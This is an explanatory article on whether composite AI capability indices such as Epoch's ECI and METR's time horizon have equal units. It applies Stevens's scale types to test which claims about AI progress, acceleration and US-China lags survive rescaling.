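# Treating the units of AI capability indices as equal steps in forecasts and policy

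## What does it mean to treat an AI index as an interval quantity?

A composite index of AI capability gives each AI model a single number, computed from its results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). No single benchmark can show a long trend, because weak models score near 0% on a hard test and strong models score near 100% on an easy one. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, points out that models now spend very little time between these extremes. An index therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale. Forecasters, AI developers and governments use the index to fit trend lines, compute rates of progress and set thresholds. In doing so, they assume that a point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale.

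Two well-known measures show why the assumption matters. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the leading models' scores lie fairly close to a straight line when plotted against release date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, found a rise of about 0.55 of the paper's units a year. The time horizon, developed by the non-profit METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It curves steeply upward on an ordinary axis, and METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) put its doubling time at about seven months since 2019. People read both charts as showing AI progress in general. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeats a description of METR's chart as "the most important chart in the world", and *On the estimation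 and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports comparisons with Moore's law and with the Keeling Curve of atmospheric carbon dioxide.

The charts can differ in shape without disagreeing about the models. Ho and colleagues fitted a conversion between the two measures, time horizon = exp(3.69 × capability − 4.58), which matched the available data fairly well (R² = 0.85). Under that formula, a steady gain of 0.55 capability units a year multiplies the time horizon by about 7.6 every year. The same progress is therefore linear on one axis and exponential on the other, though the models stay in roughly the same order. Anyone who calls progress steady or explosive has to say which axis, if either, has equal steps. Lewis (2026) says in *General capability* that talk of big leaps and small increments needs a scale on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement,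 as each degree Celsius stands for the same amount of warming. Lewis thinks that no existing measure of AI capability meets this requirement.

### Scale types and the test of meaningfulness

The vocabulary for this problem comes from the Harvard psychologist S. S. Stevens. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science had debated for seven years whether human sensation could be measured, and its members were still as divided as when they began. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, Stevens (1946) thought they were really disagreeing about the meaning of "measurement", and he proposed classifying scales by how their numbers can be changed and still serve their purpose.

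On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers carries information. Places in a race, for example, show who beat whom but not by how much. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals. Any monotone rescaling is allowed, meaning the numbers can be replaced with any others that keep the same order, even if the gaps between them change.

An interval scale adds equal differences. The rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as from 20 to 30. But the zero and the size of the unit are conventions, so one may still make a linear rescaling, x′ = ax + b with a positive, and that is exactly the step from Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale has a true zero as well. Length is one, and there the only freedom left is multiplication by a constant, which is why "twice as long" holds in inches and in centimetres alike. (Stevens also had a nominal scale, on which numbers are mere labels,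 like those on football shirts.)

It follows from these definitions that a numerical claim is about the thing measured, and not just about the numbers chosen to represent it, only if it stays true under every rescaling that the scale permits. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates this test with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so on Stevens's argument only statistics that do not depend on the choice of unit are fit for use. For temperature, readings of 10, 20 and 30 °C are 50, 68 and 86 °F. The two rises are equal in both systems, so the claim that they are equal passes the test. The claim that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C fails, because 68 is not twice 50. On an ordinal scale, the claim that two gaps are equal fails too.

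Statisticians have never all accepted this scheme. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, complain that users of Stevens's terms leave the classical criticisms unanswered and ignore decades of work in data analysis. Stevens himself was more lenient than his reputation suggests. He wrote that most scales psychologists use are ordinal and that averaging on them is strictly improper, but that it often leads to fruitful results and outlawing it would probably serve no good purpose. He warned that an average is wrong to the extent that successive steps on the scale are unequal. It seems sensible to treat AI indices the same way, allowing the arithmetic but checking which results depend on the steps being equal.

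### How three measures are built

The ECI rests on one equation, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives as

$$\text{expected score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b \times (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \text{where } \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *m* is an AI model, *b* is a benchmark, and the score is the model's expected result on that benchmark, between 0 and 1. $C_m$ is the model's capability, which is its ECI. $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and a model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope $\alpha_b$ sets how quickly scores rise around that point. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. It is the link function, which is the curve assumed to convert the gap between capability and difficulty into an expected score.

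As an example, Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty (145.4) but different slopes, 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

A Bayesian procedure estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the benchmark scores, much as chess ratings are estimated from game results. It uses no information about release dates or computing power. A model qualifies only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. The original version by Ho and colleagues fitted the same equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, using a simpler least-squares method. They chose the S-curve mostly for simplicity. They supposed that scores rise roughly in proportion to capability unless a benchmark is far too easy or far too hard, and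 then smoothed the corners where the line flattens. They also say that one number cannot really capture a model's capabilities.

The Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, is a weighted average and involves no estimated trait of this kind. Version 5.0.1 covers nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), each worth 25%. Most components are success rates. The exception is AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects that counts for 15% of the index and yields an Elo rating, a number computed from head-to-head comparisons as in chess. To include this rating in the average, the firm subtracts 500, divides by 2,000, and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. The weights then determine which gains on different tests count as equal. A gain of 200 Elo points on AA-Briefcase adds 1.5 points to the index, as does a gain of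 15 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line that counts for 10%.

METR's time horizon starts from people. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled professionals attempt the same tasks as the AI models, most of them in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and the geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the length of the task. Where no reliable time exists, an expert's figure stands in; Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of the 228 tasks in that class. METR then runs each model on the tasks several times and fits a logistic curve to its successes:

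$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

with *p* the chance of success, *t* the task length, and α and β two numbers fitted for each model. At *p* = 50% the left side is zero, so the time horizon is $2^{\alpha/\beta}$. It is a measure of how hard a task the model can manage, in human time, and has nothing to do with how long the model itself works.

Nguyen and Fithian place both the time horizon and the ECI in item-response theory, the branch of statistics that educational testing uses to compare students who sat different exams. The two measures differ in how they anchor difficulty. METR ties it to how long tasks take humans, which anyone can understand. Epoch uses only the benchmarks themselves, so it can pool many more of them, but its number is harder to interpret.

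The task collection is changing, too. In May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not support reliable measurements above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's update in November. The update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

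### Arbitrary units and arbitrary spacing

The ECI's scale is arbitrary, which is often the first objection from people who distrust the index, but this does little harm. The equation uses only differences between capability and difficulty, so adding the same constant to all of them changes no predicted score. Dividing them all by a constant and multiplying every slope by that constant also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the zero and unit by giving an older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at its high setting at 2.65. For the public index, Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 (the medium setting, according to the announcement *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index*).

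A rescaling can keep models in the same order but change the relative spacing between them. Ho and colleagues remark that o1-mini is half a "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" better than GPT-4. The table below checks that remark under two rescalings of their figures. The third column multiplies each capability score by 20 and adds 100, which is linear. The fourth applies their conversion to time horizons, which is monotone but not linear. Its entries are predictions from the formula, not METR's measurements.

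| Model | Capability (Ho and colleagues) | Capability × 20 + 100 | Predicted time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 132.0 | 4 minutes |
| o1-mini-high | 2.16 | 143.2 | 30 minutes |
| GPT-5-high | 2.65 | 153.0 | 3 hours |
| Share of the GPT-4-to-GPT-5 gap covered by o1-mini | 53% | 53% | 15% |

The linear rescaling preserves "half a jump" but changes percentages. GPT-5's figure is 66% above GPT-4's in the second column and 16% above it in the third, so "66% more capable" would depend on where the zero was set. The last column keeps the same order, but half a jump becomes about a seventh. The ranking of the three models gives no reason to prefer one column to another, and neither does any choice of anchor models, since two anchors fix only a zero and a unit.

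In the ECI, the spacing comes from the link function. Solving the equation for capability gives

$$C_m = D_b + \frac{1}{\alpha_b}\ln\left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

where *s* is the score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, the climbs from 50% to 73%, from 73% to 88% and from 88% to 95% each count as one unit of capability. A different rising curve would rank the models on that benchmark in the same order and put different distances between them. How far the benchmark data favour the logistic curve over its rivals is an empirical question, and the equation cannot answer it.

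The spacing between scores in the Artificial Analysis index depends on the weights, the choice of tests and the scoring rules, and these change often. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded three evaluations, removed one and reweighted the rest. A smaller revision that August raised scores slightly but left the rankings largely unchanged (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current AA-Briefcase is a clearer example, because version 1.1 differs from version 1 only in the statistical method that turns the comparisons into Elo ratings. The firm notes that the ratings changed while the order mostly held, which makes the revision close to a monotone rescaling.

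A model's time horizon is measured in human time, which is a ratio scale, so a four-hour horizon is twice as long as a two-hour one. This does not show that a model with the four-hour horizon is twice as capable, or even that each doubling of the horizon is an equal step in capability.

### How Epoch reads its own points

Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves. It nevertheless describes the scale as "linear", so in theory a 10-point jump should be equally "impressive" from 100 to 110 and from 140 to 150. The steepness of a trend also has no absolute meaning, but relative changes in steepness indicate faster or slower progress. The *FAQ* adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points.

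Treating an AI index as an interval quantity, in Stevens's terms, means making the consistent assumption that only its zero and unit are arbitrary. A rate of 15 points a year then means nothing by itself, but a statement that the rate rose by half is true in any units. Claims that AI progress has sped up since 2024 depend on such comparisons between rates, which may not hold under a monotone rescaling because it preserves only the order of scores.

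Stevens required an interval scale to have some operation for establishing that two intervals are equal. For temperature, he cited equal volumes of expansion. The ECI's counterpart is the logistic curve, on which a ten-point difference anywhere on the scale corresponds to the same change in the log-odds of the expected score on a given benchmark, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)). That is enough for predicting benchmark scores, as long as the curve fits. But the word "impressive" suggests something broader, which the *FAQ* offers no separate way to check. Epoch likens the ECI to an IQ test, and Stevens described intelligence tests as ordinal scales intended to approximate interval scales, which is probably a fair description of the ECI too.

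Epoch's last caveat matters more than it seems to. Epoch reports that when the index launched, a gain of 5 points went with roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that rate held across the whole range, each of the ten-point jumps in Epoch's example would quadruple the time horizon, but the jump from 140 to 150 would add 256 times as many minutes of human work as the jump from 100 to 110.

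## Which conclusions survive when the same scores are rescaled?

In 2026, people measured the gap between Chinese and American AI models in months, index points and per cent. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) used months, and put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) then judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2, released the previous December. Epoch AI used both months and points. From January to May, the best open-weight models (which anyone can download, and which include nearly all the leading Chinese models) scored on average 8 ECI points below the best closed models. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave the gap as "around 3 percent".

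A lag in months depends only on which models scored higher and when they came out. Comparing two gaps in points requires each point to be an equal step, and a percentage also requires a true zero. Other common claims fall into the same three groups.

| Holds under | Kind of claim | Example | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any monotone rescaling | Which model is ahead | Every model at the ECI frontier since 2023 has been American | Epoch AI |
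| Any monotone rescaling | When the frontier first passed a given model | China's best model first passed GPT-4 in May 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Any monotone rescaling | Lag in months | GLM-5.2 roughly matched a model six months older | CAISI |
| Any monotone rescaling | Median | o1-mini-high is the middle one of 17 notable models | Ho and colleagues |
| Any monotone rescaling | Rank correlation | Four models come in the same order on CAISI's overall score and on the coding test SWE-Bench Verified | CAISI |
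| Linear rescaling only | Comparison of gaps | The gap between open and closed models is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | Epoch AI |
| Linear rescaling only | Slope ratio | The ECI frontier rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 | Epoch AI |
| Linear rescaling only | Comparison of averages | Two Claude models average slightly more than GPT-5 and GPT-4o | Ho and colleagues |
| Linear rescaling only | Straight-line forecast | The frontier has risen 14 points a year, so it will rise 14 more next year | Epoch AI, for the rate |
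| Multiplication by a constant only (true zero) | Percentage | China's best models are around 3 percent behind | China Daily |
| Multiplication by a constant only (true zero) | "Times as capable" | GPT-5.5 (1260) is 1.6 times as capable as DeepSeek V4 Pro (800) | CAISI, for the scores |
| Multiplication by a constant only (true zero) | Doubling time | The time horizon doubles every seven months | METR |

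Rescaling can change which group of models has the higher average without changing the order of the individual models, which explains the row on averages. Ho and colleagues score Claude Opus 4 at 2.26 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 2.22, an average of 2.24. GPT-5-high (2.65) and GPT-4o (1.77) average 2.21, so the Claude pair is slightly ahead. Under the paper's conversion to time horizons, the Claude models come out at about 43 and 37 minutes, an average of 40, while the OpenAI models come out at 181 and 7 minutes, an average of 94. A median avoids this problem when the number of models is odd, because it is then the score of one model. With an even number, people usually average the middle two scores, and the problem returns.

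Some comparisons of gaps hold under any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores. If one gap contains another, it remains the larger of the two. For example, o1-mini scores between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the gap from GPT-4 to GPT-5 is always larger than the gap from o1-mini to GPT-5. But the order alone doesn't determine whether the gap from GPT-4 to o1-mini is larger than the gap from o1-mini to GPT-5.

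Claims that one score is a multiple of another need a true zero, so they fail on most indices, though not for time horizons, which are measured in minutes. On CAISI's scale, adding 1,000 to every score would change no prediction, but GPT-5.5's score would then be 1.26 times DeepSeek V4 Pro's instead of 1.6 times. The 460-point difference does have a meaning in CAISI's statistical model, where every 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. Under that model, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. This ratio is meaningful because odds have a true zero, but it depends on the model's logistic curve.

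A monotone rescaling changes the spacing between finished scores but keeps their order. Refitting an index with a different link function can also reverse the order of two models with close scores, because models are tested on different sets of benchmarks. So even the claims at the top of the table, which survive a monotone rescaling, may not survive a refit.

### Halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5

Ho and colleagues offer the "GPT-4-to-GPT-5 jump" as an intuitive unit, but say it is unclear how far to trust such intuitions. The model that falls halfway between GPT-4 and GPT-5 depends on the scale used.

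In index units, GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5-high at 2.65, so the midpoint is

$$\frac{1.60 + 2.65}{2} = 2.125$$

The nearest models in the paper's list are o1-mini-high at 2.16 and GPT-4.5 at 2.09, equally far on either side.

To find the midpoint in minutes, convert both ends with the paper's formula:

$$\text{GPT-4: } e^{3.69 \times 1.60 - 4.58} = e^{1.324} \approx 3.8 \text{ minutes}$$

$$\text{GPT-5-high: } e^{3.69 \times 2.65 - 4.58} = e^{5.199} \approx 181 \text{ minutes}$$

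Halfway between them is (3.8 + 181)/2 ≈ 92.4 minutes. Solving the formula for the index score brings this back to the original units:

$$C = \frac{\ln(92.4) + 4.58}{3.69} = \frac{4.526 + 4.58}{3.69} \approx 2.47$$

That is the score of o4-mini-high. The index midpoint of 2.125, by contrast, corresponds to only 26 minutes. It is halfway in terms of equal multiples, because multiplying GPT-4's horizon by 6.9 gives 26 minutes and multiplying by 6.9 again gives 181 minutes.

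The choice of unit changes how sharply progress seems to have accelerated. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, o1-mini in September 2024, o4-mini in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Measured in index units, the first half of the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took about 18 months, up to o1-mini, and the second half took about 11. Measured in minutes, the first half took 25 months, up to o4-mini, and the second half took less than four. Someone could therefore describe the same models, dates and ranking as a moderate speed-up in index units or an explosion in minutes.

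### Why acceleration depends on the scale

Calculus shows where the extra acceleration comes from. Let *x*(*t*) be the frontier's score at time *t*, treated as a smooth curve, and let *f* be an increasing function that replaces each score with a new one. The new score at time *t* is *f*(*x*(*t*)). By the chain rule, it rises at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x(t)) = f'(x)\,x'$$

Here *x*′ is the speed on the old scale. The factor *f*′(*x*) works like an exchange rate, giving the number of new units that one old unit is worth at that score. It is positive, because *f* keeps the order. Differentiating again gives the acceleration:

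$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2} f(x(t)) = f''(x)\,x'^2 + f'(x)\,x''$$

The term *f*′(*x*)*x*″ is the old acceleration converted to the new scale at the current conversion rate. If it were the only term, a speed-up on one scale would be a speed-up on all of them. The term *f*″(*x*)*x*′² arises because the conversion rate changes as the score rises. It doesn't depend on whether progress was speeding up on the old scale, so even at constant speed, with *x*″ = 0, the new curve bends in the same direction as *f*. Because speed is squared, this effect is four times as large for a frontier that moves twice as fast.

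For a linear rescaling, *f*″ is zero everywhere and this term disappears. Claims about acceleration therefore require more than an ordinal scale, and an interval scale is enough.

For the conversion to minutes, *f*″/*f*′ is 3.69 at every score, so the frontier appears to accelerate in minutes unless *x*″ is below −3.69*x*′². At the paper's rate of 0.55 units a year, that threshold is about −1.1 units a year per year, and any milder slowdown on the index still appears as acceleration in minutes. A slowdown at the threshold, if it continued at the same rate, would stop progress on the index in six months.

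Any steadily rising curve can also be made straight. Choose the *f* that replaces each score with the date on which the frontier reached it. Higher scores get later dates, so the order is intact, and the frontier on this new scale gains exactly one year per year. The formula confirms it. For this choice *f*′ = 1/*x*′ and *f*″ = −*x*″/*x*′³, and so

$$f''(x)\,x'^2 + f'(x)\,x'' = -\frac{x''}{x'} + \frac{x''}{x'} = 0$$

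Once the curve is straight, rescaling the scores again can bend it into any other rising shape, so the release dates and the order of the scores alone cannot show whether AI progress has accelerated.

Real frontiers move in jumps, so people usually compare average speeds over two periods. Suppose that the frontier goes from score *a* to score *b* in the earlier period and from *b* to *c* in the later one. On the new scale, the earlier gain is

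$$f(b) - f(a) = \int_a^b f'(x)\,dx = \bar{f'}_{ab} \times (b - a)$$

where the bar marks the average exchange rate over the scores from *a* to *b*. The later gain has the same form, and the lengths of the two periods do not change. Dividing one speed by the other gives

$$\text{new slope ratio} = \text{old slope ratio} \times \frac{\bar{f'}_{bc}}{\bar{f'}_{ab}}$$

This is exact for speeds computed from the first and last scores of each period. The same logic applies to slopes from a least-squares fit, but the weighting is more complicated.

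Between GPT-4 and o1-mini-high, one index unit corresponded to an average of 46 minutes. Between o1-mini-high and GPT-5-high, it corresponded to an average of 309 minutes, or 6.67 times as many. The ratio of the later slope to the earlier one is therefore 6.67 times as large in minutes as in index units. The table adds two other rescalings that keep the models in the same order.

| Scale | Gain per month, GPT-4 to o1-mini | Gain per month, o1-mini to GPT-5 | Slope ratio |
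|---|---|---|---|
| Index units (*C*) | 0.031 | 0.045 | 1.46 |
| Predicted time horizon, in minutes | 1.4 | 14 | 9.7 |
| Release date, in months | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −*e*^(−2*C*) | 0.0015 | 0.0008 | 0.50 |

The table includes the function in the last row because the ranking gives no grounds for excluding it, although nobody has proposed measuring AI capability with it. On that scale, progress slowed by half. Three models are far too few for a serious estimate of acceleration, but adding more would not remove the factor in the formula.

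The same problem affects comparisons between two groups of developers over a single period if one group scores higher than the other. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) found that Chinese labs had been gaining on the Artificial Analysis index faster than American ones since about autumn 2025. One possible reason was that points might be harder to gain near the top of the index, which stops at 100. Scaling01 therefore applied the logit, ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which stretches both ends of the scale. The Chinese developers Moonshot and Z.ai still reached higher peak speeds. This makes the finding more credible, since the logit was the most obvious rescaling that might have reversed it, though a stronger stretch at the top could still do so.

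### Why a lag survives and a lead does not

A trailing model's lag in months stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of scores. Suppose a new model scores *c*, so that its lag is measured from the date the frontier first reached *c*. After rescaling, the model scores *f*(*c*), and the frontier first reached *f*(*c*) on the same date, because a rescaled frontier score is at least *f*(*c*) exactly when the original score was at least *c*. Months are also a ratio scale, so it is meaningful to average lags or say that one is twice as long as another.

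A leading model has no such date, because the frontier had never reached its score before. To call it "seven months ahead of trend", one has to extend the trend line into the future and find when it reaches that score. scaling01 similarly distinguishes a backward-looking gap (how long ago the frontier was at the laggard's current level) from a forward-looking gap (how long the laggard will need to reach today's frontier), and treats estimating the second as forecasting.

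A model's estimated lead over the frontier can depend on the scale used to draw the trend line, as an invented example shows. Suppose the frontier rises steadily over one year from 2.10 to 2.65 on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and two more models come out on the last day, one at 2.10 and one at 2.97. The model at 2.10 is twelve months behind. The model at 2.97 is 0.32 units above a trend line that rises 0.55 units a year, so it is seven months ahead. In minutes, the frontier rises from 24 to 181 during the year, and the two new models are at 24 and 590. The trailing model is still twelve months behind. But a straight line through the frontier's first and last values rises 157 minutes a year, and at that pace the frontier would need another 31 months to reach 590.

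Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives an example of such a lead. Epoch combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into a cyber version of the ECI and drew a linear trend from early 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Mythos Preview scores higher than GPT-5.5 however the index is rescaled. But the 7-month estimate holds only if the trend is linear in cyber-ECI points, and the interval doesn't account for the choice of scale. Once another developer's model reaches the same score, the lead can be measured without a trend line, as the lag between the two models.

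Published lags vary in how much they depend on the way scores are scaled, and Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models hardly depends on it. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. To judge significance, it resampled the benchmark scores many times, refitted the index each time, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the leader in at least 5% of the samples. Within each sample, only the order of the models' scores matters. The average lag was four months. It would be six if Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be strictly higher, so the result depends on how much statistical doubt one allows, but not on the spacing of the scores.

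Epoch AI's finding that China has lagged the United States by an average of seven months since 2023 depends slightly on how the scores are scaled. Epoch counted two models as equal if they scored within one ECI point of each other, and rescaling may change which models meet that threshold. In that data, the Chinese model Qwen3-Max scored 145.28 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.76, a difference of 1.48. Compressing that part of the scale by a third would bring the difference below one point, so the two models would count as equal, and China's lag at that time would shrink by the length of time o3 had been the leading American model.

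A lag read off fitted trend lines is less robust to rescaling, because it is the horizontal distance between two lines, and a line that is straight on one scale is curved on another. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI found a lag of eight months both by matching models and by comparing trend lines. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old, and the American trend line ran roughly eight months ahead of the Chinese one. Because the two results agree, the choice of method matters little here. In its later assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI again drew straight lines through the frontier models from o1 onwards, but it used the safer method for its main finding and named the earlier model that GLM-5.2 matched.

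The methods give different estimates for Moonshot's Kimi K3. Using preliminary ECI scores, scaling01 placed it between GPT-5.3-Codex, which was 5.29 months old, and GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.37 months old. Rescaling the scores cannot change those ages or move Kimi K3 outside that range. scaling01's central estimate of 5.27 months comes from linear interpolation between the two models' scores, so rescaling could shift it anywhere within the range. The fitted trend lines gave 6.08 months, which is outside the range.

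Frontier models are released at irregular intervals, so a model that scores just below one of them may be dated to another that came out months earlier. scaling01 prefers fitted lines because they smooth out this effect and show whether the gap is closing, but concedes that they depend on the choice of regression model and hide breaks in the trend. It seems best to report the bracket as the measured lag and to treat the distance between the lines as a description of the trend.

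A lag that survives rescaling can still change under a different index, because the new index can rank the models in a different order. On the Artificial Analysis index, the bracket for Kimi K3's lag was only 1.22 to 1.61 months. The difference comes from which tests each index includes, and rescaling the scores cannot determine which tests should count.

### Moving the curve together with the data

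The invented example fitted a straight line to minutes, which hardly anyone would do. The problem is limited because a forecast does not change if the forecaster transforms the curve along with the data. GPT-5-high scores 2.65 on the index, and a year of progress at 0.55 units would raise that to 3.20, which the conversion formula turns into about 1,380 minutes, or 23 hours. In minutes, the equivalent curve starts at 181 and grows 7.6-fold in a year, reaching the same 23 hours. As long as the conversion formula holds, extending a straight line on the index gives the same forecast as extending the matching exponential in the time horizon.

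The leading model in the invented example likewise stays seven months ahead of the trend when its score is rescaled from 2.97 to 590 minutes and the straight trend line becomes an exponential curve.

Rescaling changes which curve looks like the simple default, because the usual first choice is a straight line on whatever axis the chart has. A straight line in minutes through the invented year would put the frontier at 338 minutes a year later. That is 2.82 in index units, a gain of 0.17 instead of the 0.55 given by a straight line in index units. The two forecasts match at the start and end of the invented year and diverge immediately afterward.

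Past data can rule out some of these curves. Halfway through the invented year, steady progress on the index would have put the frontier at 66 minutes, while a straight line in minutes would have put it at 102. A forecaster with a good record of the releases in between would notice the difference. Past data helps much less in choosing between curves that fit it about equally well and diverge later. People tend to pick the simplest of these, but the choice of axis can change which one looks simplest, because a curve that bends on one axis may be straight on another.

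For a forecast to stay the same after rescaling, the errors must be rescaled along with the curve. Least squares minimises the squared distances between the curve and the data, and those distances depend on the scale. In minutes, a 20% miss is 36 minutes on a three-hour horizon but less than a minute on a four-minute horizon, so the newest models, which have the longest horizons, dominate the fit. On a logarithmic scale, the two misses count almost equally. Two people can therefore fit equivalent curves to the same scores and get slightly different forecasts.

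scaling01's treatment of the Artificial Analysis index shows how a forecaster can handle this in practice. Because the index cannot go below 0 or above 100, scaling01 fitted an S-shaped curve to it over time, and used straight lines for the ECI, which has no limits. To convert one index into the other, scaling01 first applied the logit to the Artificial Analysis scores, and this reduced the average error of the conversion by 37%. The logit leaves every model in its place, so a rank correlation between the two indices would have been identical before and after. The improvement came entirely from the spacing.

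## Is there evidence that the units of AI indices are equal?

Gaps in capability can't be compared directly, so any evidence that the units are equal has to be indirect. If measures based on different data put the models at similar relative distances, the spacing is less likely to be an accident of one method. The ECI does agree in this way with METR's time horizon and with training compute (the amount of calculation used to train a model), but only after taking the logarithm of those two quantities.

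### Agreement with time horizons and training compute

Ho and colleagues converted capability to time horizon by fitting a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the horizon. They fitted the line on a random 60% or so of the models METR had measured and checked it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for single benchmarks, though only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for the same exercise. GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, reached 0.75. The mathematics test FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The coding test SWE-Bench Verified had a negative R², which means its line predicted worse than guessing the average.

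Capability also rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. For models that share a training recipe, Ho and colleagues write this as

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b$$

where *F* is training compute, *k* is the gain from more compute, and *b* reflects the quality of the algorithms. Three families of Meta's Llama models gave an average *k* of 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 capability units. The capability estimates do not use compute, so nothing forced this line to be straight.

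Putting the two relations together gives

$$\text{time horizon} \propto e^{3.69\,C} \propto F^{\,3.69 \times 0.168} \approx F^{\,0.62}$$

Within a family, then, ten times the compute should lengthen the time horizon about fourfold. This power law doesn't include capability, and it relates minutes to units of calculation, which are both ratio scales, so it would hold however the index was spaced. The ECI's spacing is the one that makes the index rise in a straight line with both the logarithm of compute and the logarithm of the time horizon.

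The roughly straight plots of the index against log horizons and log compute are some evidence against large local distortions in its scale. If a peculiarity of its benchmarks stretched the index between, say, o1-mini and o3, both plots would bend in that region.

The linear relationships among the three scales are not evidence against a distortion that all three share. Someone who measured capability by $e^{3.69C}$ would find it proportional to the time horizon and to a power of compute, and these relationships are just as simple. Taking the logarithm of the horizon treats the step from four to eight minutes as equal to the step from four to eight hours. The data are compatible with that choice but don't require it.

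Lewis offers a reason for measuring capability by the logarithm of task time. In psychological research, the times people take to finish tasks tend to follow a lognormal distribution, and a more able person tends to be faster by a constant factor. METR's own staff were about ten times as fast as its hired testers on tasks from maintaining METR's code, and few people would call them ten times as capable. Treating each minute as an equal step also has odd results. METR put Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 at 719, so that one update would count for more than all the progress from the beginning of computing to Opus 4.5. Lewis still thinks the choice of scale is partly a matter of taste, since time might be the real measure of capability and our intuitions might be logarithmic, as our sense of brightness roughly is.

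The compute relation also has weaknesses. Each Llama family had only four models, and the estimates of *k* ran from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2, so a tenfold increase in compute corresponded to a gain of 0.28 to 0.46 units. Ho and colleagues could not explain the low figure for Llama 3.1, and they note in an appendix that the relation might not be linear. They also chose an S-shaped link function partly because benchmark scores were already known to roughly follow an S-curve as compute grows. If scores follow a logistic curve in log compute, a logistic link will produce capability estimates that rise linearly with log compute. Part of the agreement with compute therefore results from the choice of link function.

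### Two curves that fit equally well

The link function can be tested more directly by replacing it. Ho and colleagues refitted the index with a clipped straight line:

$$\text{expected score} = \text{clip}\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b),\,[0,1]\big)$$

Under this rule, a benchmark score stays at 0% until capability passes $D_b$, then rises in a straight line to 100% and stays there. The two curves are similar in the middle of the range, but near the ends they imply very different gains in capability for the same rise in score. The table shows these gains for a single benchmark, each relative to the gain for a rise from 50% to 60%.

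| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Clipped straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 60% | 1 | 1 |
| 80% to 90% | 2.0 | 1 |
| 90% to 99% | 5.9 | 0.9 |

Ho and colleagues compared the curves with ten-fold cross-validation. They hid a tenth of the scores, fitted each curve to the rest, predicted the hidden scores, and repeated this until every score had been hidden once. The logistic curve had an R² of 0.8641 and the clipped line 0.8683.

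Two other statistics in the same comparison, AIC and BIC, favour the logistic curve instead. Both measure fit to the full data, with a penalty for extra parameters. Each version has 253 parameters, so the penalties cancel, and the logistic curve's 18-point advantage comes from a squared error about 1.4% smaller. The 1,324 errors are probably not independent, because so many involve the same models and benchmarks. The usual rule of thumb, which would treat 18 points as decisive, assumes that they are. On the hidden scores, the clipped line's squared error was about 3% smaller, so it seems fair to call the comparison a tie.

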